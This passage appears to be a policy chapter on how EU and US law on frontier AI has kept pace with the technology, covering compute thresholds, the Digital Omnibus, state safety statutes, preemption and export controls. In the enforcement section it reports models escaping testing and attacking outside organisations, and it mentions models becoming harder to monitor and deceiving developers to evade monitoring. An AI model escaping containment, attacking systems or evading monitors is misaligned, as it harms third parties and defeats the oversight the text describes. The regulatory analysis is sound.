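The ozone treaty's members could quickly revise limits on known chemicals, but adding a new chemical took a slower procedure. The European Union faced a similar problem before its AI law had passed. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, wrote the first draft in 2021, and by 2023 the AI products that worried people most were of a kind the draft did not mention.

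### A draft about uses

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by what their makers intended them for. The same image-recognition method can sort holiday photographs or pick a suspect out of a crowd, and a mistake does far more harm in the second case. The proposal would have banned a few practices, imposed safety duties on a list of "high-risk" uses and left most other software alone. The list named broad areas, such as law enforcement, and particular uses within them, such as assessing how likely someone is to reoffend. Before selling a high-risk system, its maker would have had to manage its risks, meet standards for data quality and check that it complied with the law. This approach suited companies that built one system for one job.

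A general-purpose model can write a poem, screen job applicants or help a programmer, and its developer may not know which of these a customer will use it for. Tekla Emborg points out in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the 2021 proposal did not define such models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached 100 million users in two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook.

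Parliament and the national governments then had to fit these models into a bill about uses of AI, and they argued over the models until the last weeks of negotiation. AI companies lobbied to keep the models out of the Act, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on two levels of duty. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable or influential ones, must also address large-scale dangers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these dangers.

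The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. Emborg rightly treats the late rewriting as an example of the pacing problem, but the slow procedure also helped. If legislators had passed the Commission's text within a year, the EU would have had a new law that barely applied to ChatGPT. Because the bill was still under negotiation, they could correct it without repealing anything.

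### The 10²⁵ threshold

The negotiators used training compute to identify the most capable models. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total to train it. (American rules have mostly set the threshold at 10²⁶.) The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training such models at tens of millions of euros each and noted that only a handful of companies were developing them. A provider can dispute the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk.

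A simple formula gives a rough total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words it learns from. To process one token, a computer performs about 2 operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more operations per parameter.

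Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same number of tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above it. Both examples are close to models that Meta released in 2024. At 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters, but the smaller model could also cross it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

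### Why the line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on these models in August 2026, 32 months after negotiators agreed on the threshold. With a halving time of eight months, the compute needed for a given capability would have halved four times by then. A developer could have matched a 2023 model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using only 10²⁵ / 2⁴, or about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example uses ten times that amount and is still below the threshold.

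| Halving time | Reduction over 32 months | Compute that matches a 10²⁵ model of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | about 84-fold | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 8 months | 16-fold | 6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 14 months | about 5-fold | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Epoch AI's data end in 2023, and the pace may have changed since. METR's time horizons have grown faster in recent years, but part of that growth comes from larger training runs, so it can't be converted into a halving time. The range in the table is wide, but even at the slowest rate the matching model falls far below the line.

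The threshold also covers more models each year, as Dickinson and Frazier warned. The EU should keep raising it if it wants to cover only the few most advanced models, but keep lowering it if it wants to cover every model with a given dangerous ability.

The formula also leaves out some of the computation that makes recent models capable. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour those that scored well. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts. Generating them takes 2 operations per parameter per token, or 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training on all of them takes another 4.2 × 10²⁴. Added to the original 6.3 × 10²⁴, that makes about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which puts the model above the threshold. The Act covers this computation better than the formula does,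 because it counts cumulative training compute, and its preamble includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

Neither the formula nor the Act's threshold counts the compute used when someone runs the model. Many models now work through a problem at length before answering, and they can often solve harder problems when given more time. At 2 operations per parameter per token, a 70-billion-parameter model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. A company can therefore make a model noticeably more capable after release without bringing it closer to the threshold.

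Developers of models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP still have duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 10²³ FLOP as a rough sign that a model counts as general-purpose, so developers of most of the models that drift makes dangerous would still have to provide documentation and have a copyright policy. They would not have to assess systemic risks, though, which is the duty that matters most for a dangerous model.

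### Changing the Act without a new law

The Act's drafters expected some of this and let the Commission change certain details by delegated act. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments sit, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by three months. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold this way when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts for five years from August 2024, then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

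METR's time horizon takes more than three months to double, so the procedure is fast enough for AI. But the Commission does not appear to have used it to change the threshold, which was 10²⁵ in the 2023 agreement and apparently still is. The Commission may be waiting for better evidence, or it may not have decided which of the two kinds of drift to correct.

The Commission can also add or change particular high-risk uses by delegated act, but only within the areas the Act already lists. In 2023 the Parliament wanted to let it change the areas as well. Emborg's Verfassungsblog article favoured this broader power as a remedy for the pacing problem. She acknowledged the objection that unelected officials would be rewriting a law, but replied that the Parliament and the Council could block any change or revoke the power. She also thought these measures would probably not be enough.

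The Commission can designate an individual model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) include the model's parameters, data, training compute, autonomy and number of users. Designation could therefore cover a small but dangerous model that drift had left below the threshold. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the Commission to such models. The Commission has not publicly designated one so far.

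The EU has made more use of codes of practice, which explain in detail how a company can meet the Act's general duties. Independent experts drafted the code for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025), companies that sign and follow the code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta said it would not. A company that does not sign must show compliance some other way, so it still has legal duties, unlike the firms outside NIH's voluntary scheme for recombinant DNA. Experts can update a code faster than legislators can amend a statute, but a signatory that dislikes a stricter version can leave.

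The scheduled reviews are slower. Article 112 requires the Commission to check every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. It issued its first report on these lists in May 2026. It must also report by August 2028 on whether to add new high-risk areas, and by August 2029 on the Act as a whole. Both reviews then repeat every four years, the same interval as in the ozone treaty.

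| Tool | What it can change | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | Compute threshold; uses within listed high-risk areas | Apparently none |
| Designation | Duties of a single model | None made public |
| Code of practice | Detailed ways to comply | General-purpose models (2025); labelling of AI-generated content (2026) |
| Yearly review | Nothing directly; it can recommend changes | First report, May 2026 |
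| New legislation | Anything in the Act | Digital Omnibus, July 2026 |

### The Digital Omnibus

The biggest revision so far required new legislation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. Parliament and the Council adopted it as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties for high-risk AI systems would have started. The process took eight months, compared with 40 for the original Act.

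| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National test environments where companies can try out AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

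According to the regulation's preamble, the high-risk duties were delayed mainly because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that translate the Act's requirements into practical steps, and governments had been late in setting up the authorities that would supervise compliance. The preamble also describes the burden on companies as heavier than expected.

The argument that the postponement was a sensible correction starts with those standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, it has to guess what a regulator will consider adequate data or sufficient human oversight, and it may have to rebuild its system when the standard arrives. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the extra time lets companies have standards and guidance before the duties begin. A standards body has an interest in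 this argument, but the problem was real. If the duties had begun on time, the many businesses that use AI for hiring or lending, many of them small, would have borne the expense of this uncertainty.

The amendments also kept the duties of general-purpose model providers and made other parts of the Act stricter. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained wider powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model. It can now inspect business premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover.

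Legislators also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of real people without their consent. In January 2026 the Commission had opened an investigation into the social network X after users found such images there, made with X's AI tool Grok. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). They came less than a year after the scandal, partly because a bill amending the Act was already before legislators.

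The wording of the bans also departs from the 2021 approach. They cover systems whose makers intend them to produce such images and systems that foreseeably and repeatably do so because the maker has not taken adequate precautions. A company can therefore no longer avoid the ban by citing a harmless intended use.

One can argue that the EU yielded to industry. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked it to suspend key parts of the Act for two years. The EU delayed one group of high-risk duties by 16 months and the other by 12, but did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. Companies also supply many of the experts who write technical standards, so an industry can gain extra time when its own experts miss a deadline. This does not show that the experts worked slowly on purpose.

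The Omnibus also made changes that late standards do not explain. Since February 2025, companies had had to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level. The earlier duty had applied for almost 18 months before the change, although the euaiact.com guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* states that the package rolled back nothing already in force. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk requirements, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

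The delay will also have a lasting effect because the Act exempts older systems. A high-risk system already on sale when the duties begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, and the maker can keep selling new units. Postponing the duties by 16 months therefore gives companies that much longer to launch exempt systems. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but a private employer could use an exempt hiring tool indefinitely. In Collingridge's terms, the postponement gives businesses more time to become dependent on products that the law will then have little power to change.

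On this evidence, the postponement was defensible, since regulators could hardly have enforced requirements that nobody had yet specified. But legislators could have delayed the duties without enlarging the exemption, and weakening the rule on staff knowledge did not speed up the standards. The Commission first proposed starting the high-risk duties once standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they were late. The adopted text sets fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan for. If the standards are late again, legislators will face the same pressure to postpone in 2027.

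### First use of the enforcement powers

Providers of general-purpose models had to comply from August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027. For the first year, the Commission could not punish providers. The AI Office spent that year in talks that the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues", and it still prefers this method. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or make it withdraw a model from the EU market.

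In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor joined the informal talks. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found supervision before August very cooperative. His *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* interprets the new requests as a sign that the office expects companies to have finished preparing.

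Incidents that summer posed a harder test. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during testing. In October the Commission asked both companies for details. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission later sent further questions, some of them about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

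Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents because they think it applies only to models already on the market. But a Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that, while the EU would not apply the rules to testing as such, they would apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. That reading would let the Commission act after an escape, but it is a weak basis for requiring precautions beforehand. Bloomberg's unnamed sources suggest that the incidents could instead be treated as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

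This gap resembles the one that ChatGPT exposed. The 2021 draft assumed that harm would come from particular uses of AI. The 2023 text added rules for the models themselves but still attached many duties to putting a model on the market. In these cases, the damage came from tests that companies were running on their own models.

By early December 2026 the Commission had not fined anyone under these powers. Bloomberg's sources expected it to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Proceedings could worsen relations with the United States, whose president, Donald Trump, accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

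The Commission's decisions depend heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check those declarations itself, including the compute figures that determine which models the strictest rules cover. Checking them would take more specialists than the AI Office had before enforcement began, when only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

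## United States law: federal orders, state statutes and the fight over preemption

The EU put its main rules for AI into one law, the AI Act, but the United States has no equivalent. Since 2023 it has governed frontier AI through presidential orders, three state statutes and, for 18 days in June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department to one company. Each measure covers much less than the AI Act, and several were easy to undo. The American record is therefore a test of the advice to act early in small, reversible steps. Officials reversed or weakened some of these measures, though more often after an election or lobbying than because of new evidence about AI.

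### The reporting order of 2023

President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), signed on 30 October 2023, required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to tell the government about the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and the Commerce Department had to keep the thresholds up to date. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence.

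This was close to what advocates of reversible early steps recommend. The duty imposed little burden, it applied to models larger than any then known, and officials could change the threshold without Congress. But the duty lasted less than 15 months. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, as Lewis Brisbois' *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* (2026) notes. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule four months earlier but had not finished it.

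The states adopted the order's figure of 10²⁶ FLOP and have kept it since the order ended. If the compute needed for a given level of performance still halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, performance that would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 takes only about 4 × 10²⁴ today.

### California's veto and second attempt

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. According to a California Assembly analysis, operators of large computer clusters would also have had to check who their customers were. *SB 1047* would also have required a state agency to issue regulations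 every year to update the definition of a covered model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that it could give the public a false sense of security because it singled out models by size and cost, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed.

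His first objection was sound, as the drift in compute thresholds shows. Following his second would have led California towards rules based on uses, the approach taken in the EU's 2021 draft, which had no rules that covered ChatGPT. In his third, he overlooked the yearly regulations, which would have made SB 1047 easier to adapt than any of the state laws that followed.

On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the first frontier AI safety law in the country. Legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. According to a California Assembly analysis (2025), they dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation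 which developers the law covers. These concessions helped the bill pass, but they also removed the means of checking companies' claims and keeping the law current.

### Three statutes from one template

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's SB 53. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The comparison below draws on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

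| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| What large developers publish | Safety framework; risk summary with each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary of each audit and a redacted copy |
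| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones |
| Official advice on updating the law | Yearly from January 2027 | Yearly from January 2028 | Yearly from January 2029 |

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Each developer writes its own, and none of the three states specifies what the safeguards must be. But the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so the Attorney General can now enforce what used to be a voluntary promise. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

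New York had considered going further. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing any model they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate*. The original maximum fines were $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes and signed them on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final law omits the ban and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

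A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Under the AI Act, it could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The money alone from state fines will not deter a large developer, but the fines may still matter because a lawsuit by an attorney general brings bad publicity and the penalties apply to each violation.

Illinois restored the audits that California dropped. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. In Illinois, an independent auditor with access to the unredacted documents will check the developer's compliance with its framework every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the findings. An auditor could still find that a company had fully complied with a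 weak framework. Akerman compares the law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose their risks and leaves others to judge those risks.

The reporting duties also have a high threshold. A "critical safety incident" generally requires a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The main exception covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring and so materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026 would probably not have qualified. A state that relies on these reports could therefore fail to learn of near misses that warn of worse incidents.

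All three laws provide for yearly reviews, but the reviews are not binding. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this. But the definitions change only if the legislature adopts the recommendations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The European Commission, by contrast, can change its compute threshold itself.

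New York's law is the easiest to revise. It creates an office, funded by the large developers, within the Department of Financial Services. The office can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements without a new statute, though the law does not appear to let it change the 10²⁶ threshold.

### Who should write the rules

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject one broad attempt to preempt state AI laws. In December, Trump tried to achieve part of this with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

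A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump's order worked indirectly. It created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to withhold some money from states with laws it considered onerous. The money came from a $42.5 billion broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026). These threats did not stop states from regulating frontier models. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following year.

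The White House also asked Congress to legislate. The December order called for a proposal to create a national standard that would override conflicting state laws, and Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* mentions the legislative recommendations that followed in 2026.

Supporters of a single national rule argue that companies cannot efficiently comply with 50 different state rules. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation when American competitiveness depends on it. Andy Jung of TechFreedom adds that the longer Congress waits, the harder preemption gets, because states keep adopting their own laws. This is the Collingridge dilemma applied to legislation, with state laws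 becoming entrenched instead of a technology.

Supporters of state experiments argue that several legislatures can try different rules while nobody knows which will work. Other states can copy Illinois's audits if they prove useful, and only Illinois has to repeal them if they waste money. Critics of preemption also fear that a national law would replace strong state protections with weaker ones. However, a developer serving the whole country may have to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, so one legislature's mistake can affect other states.

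The patchwork of state laws is more serious on some subjects than others. Law firms describe SB 315 differently. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say it adds to a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model emerging among the states. The second description fits frontier safety better, because the three laws share their main definitions and a developer can use much of the same paperwork for all of them. The laws also let the states accept incident reports made under an equally strict federal rule. State laws on hiring, deepfakes and discrimination vary much more. Within their own borders, California and Illinois have sought uniformity by barring cities from regulating frontier developers' safety separately.

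The most developed compromise in Congress was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft released on 4 June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Broadband Breakfast, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI but let them regulate how people use it. In return, large developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests models by agreement with companies, would oversee these requirements with $300 million over three years.

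The main federal duties and the freeze on state laws would expire together after three years unless Congress renewed them. If Congress deadlocked, the subject would return to the states instead of going unregulated, which avoids a common weakness of sunset clauses. But at METR's latest doubling time, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 1,000-fold in those three years, and states could not pass new rules on AI development in response.

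House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer advocates also objected, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, would override only state laws that conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026). That would leave states more room to regulate, but companies might need years of litigation to learn which state rules had survived.

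### Federal action after Claude Mythos

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview changed the Trump administration's approach. The model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. This ability can help defenders repair systems or attackers break into them. In May, CAISI made new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

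Trump planned to sign a broader order on 21 May. Under a draft, the government would have asked companies for access to their most capable models 90 days before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). He postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The order he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, cut the period to at most 30 days.

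The order cites only the president's general authority under the Constitution and federal law, and it instructs agencies, not companies. The agencies must design a voluntary scheme for developers to submit models before release. A classified set of tests measures a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough for the scheme to cover. This follows the danger more closely than a threshold based on training compute would, and officials can change the tests without legislation. But the order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models, so a developer can refuse to take part.

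The public cannot judge whether the tests are any good. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that in August the White House told companies what the scheme involved but had no plans to publish it. Keeping the attacks themselves secret is reasonable, but there is less reason to hide what companies agree to do.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted two AI models without the developer's consent. An American company had told officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included foreign nationals inside the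 United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate out foreign users at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

The letter relied on two export-control powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An existing regulation also lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

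Neither power had been used this way before. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

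Export law was also a poor fit for the danger. An American criminal could misuse a model as easily as a foreign criminal could, while a Canadian hospital trying to repair its software would need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department regularly sends such private letters to chip exporters, often before it publishes a general rule. The article argues that without broader AI safety rules, officials may have only one-off private directives, which leave other companies unsure what they must do.

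On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement entirely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026).

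Few regulators have restricted a product and reversed themselves so quickly. The government kept the pacing problem under control for those 18 days by acting without a published standard, a hearing or a clear legal basis. If a court rejects its reading of export law, the government will have no obvious way to do the same again.

### Amodei's case for binding tests

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued that month for giving the government a proper power to block dangerous models. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* uses the Collingridge dilemma to defend the company's changing advice. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, people could foresee that AI might help someone make a biological weapon or act dangerously by itself, but they did not know what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He thinks detailed laws at that point would probably have required a lot of useless paperwork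 and missed the real dangers. He says this happened with Anthropic's own voluntary rules, and that the same concern gave him mixed feelings about SB 1047.

He therefore thought disclosure laws were the right first step, because they would produce evidence for better-targeted laws later. Mythos Preview convinced him that it was time for those laws. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they can carry passengers, and thinks even stricter rules may be needed if models come to resemble nuclear material.

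Amodei argues persuasively that rules should tighten in stages, but disclosure laws had hardly begun to do what he expects of them. When he wrote, California's law had been in force for about five months and New York's had not yet taken effect. The evidence he cites came mainly from what Anthropic's own model could do. If a company has to build a dangerous capability before legislators will act on it, the law will always come after the first model that has it. Amodei worries that current policy is at least a year behind.

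The accompanying proposal, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the states' threshold. It would apply to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, so it would include well-funded developers with few customers. Developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research and so increases the other three. Independent evaluators would review the results. The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as its proposal.

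Anthropic also wants safeguards against misuse of the blocking power, and it accepts that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach and adapt it as models and outside testing improve. A law that began this way could be much weaker than the rest of the proposal suggests.

Suppose a law let the government block a model only after showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. That standard is much harder to meet than the "significant" risk in Anthropic's proposal, and by the time officials could meet it, they might have little time left to prevent the disaster. Requiring them to persuade a judge would still be useful, because it would guard against orders like the Commerce Department's private letter. But a court could provide that protection while applying the lower standard, and it could hear urgent cases quickly.

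Some critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue capture and of harming start-ups. The accusation is weakened by the thresholds in the state laws and in Anthropic's proposal, which exempt nearly all start-ups, though a growing rival would eventually face costs that Anthropic could more easily afford. A company could also pursue capture by calling for strict regulation in public and then lobbying for a milder law. Legislators can guard against this by comparing any wording a developer suggests to them with what it has asked for publicly.

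### Congress in December 2026

By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed neither a general safety law for frontier AI nor a law preempting the states. Bills still pending when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The next Congress will have Democratic majorities of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. But Democrats have not agreed on a bill. They also disagree on whether a special House panel should handle AI, because some incoming committee leaders want to keep the subject in their own committees.

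They will also need Republican help. Senators usually need 60 votes to end debate on a bill, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A federal law will therefore probably have to combine duties that Democrats want with some of the preemption that Trump wants, much as the Obernolte–Trahan draft did.

Lau and colleagues expect the states may move faster. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and each new state law will make a national standard harder to negotiate. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January, within days of the new Congress's first meeting.

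## AI companies' own safety frameworks

California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer writes the framework and may rewrite it. Companies began publishing these documents before any law required it. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A company can revise its rules within days of learning something new, faster than a parliament can usually change a law, but it can also drop a rule as soon as following it becomes expensive.

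### How an if-then rule works

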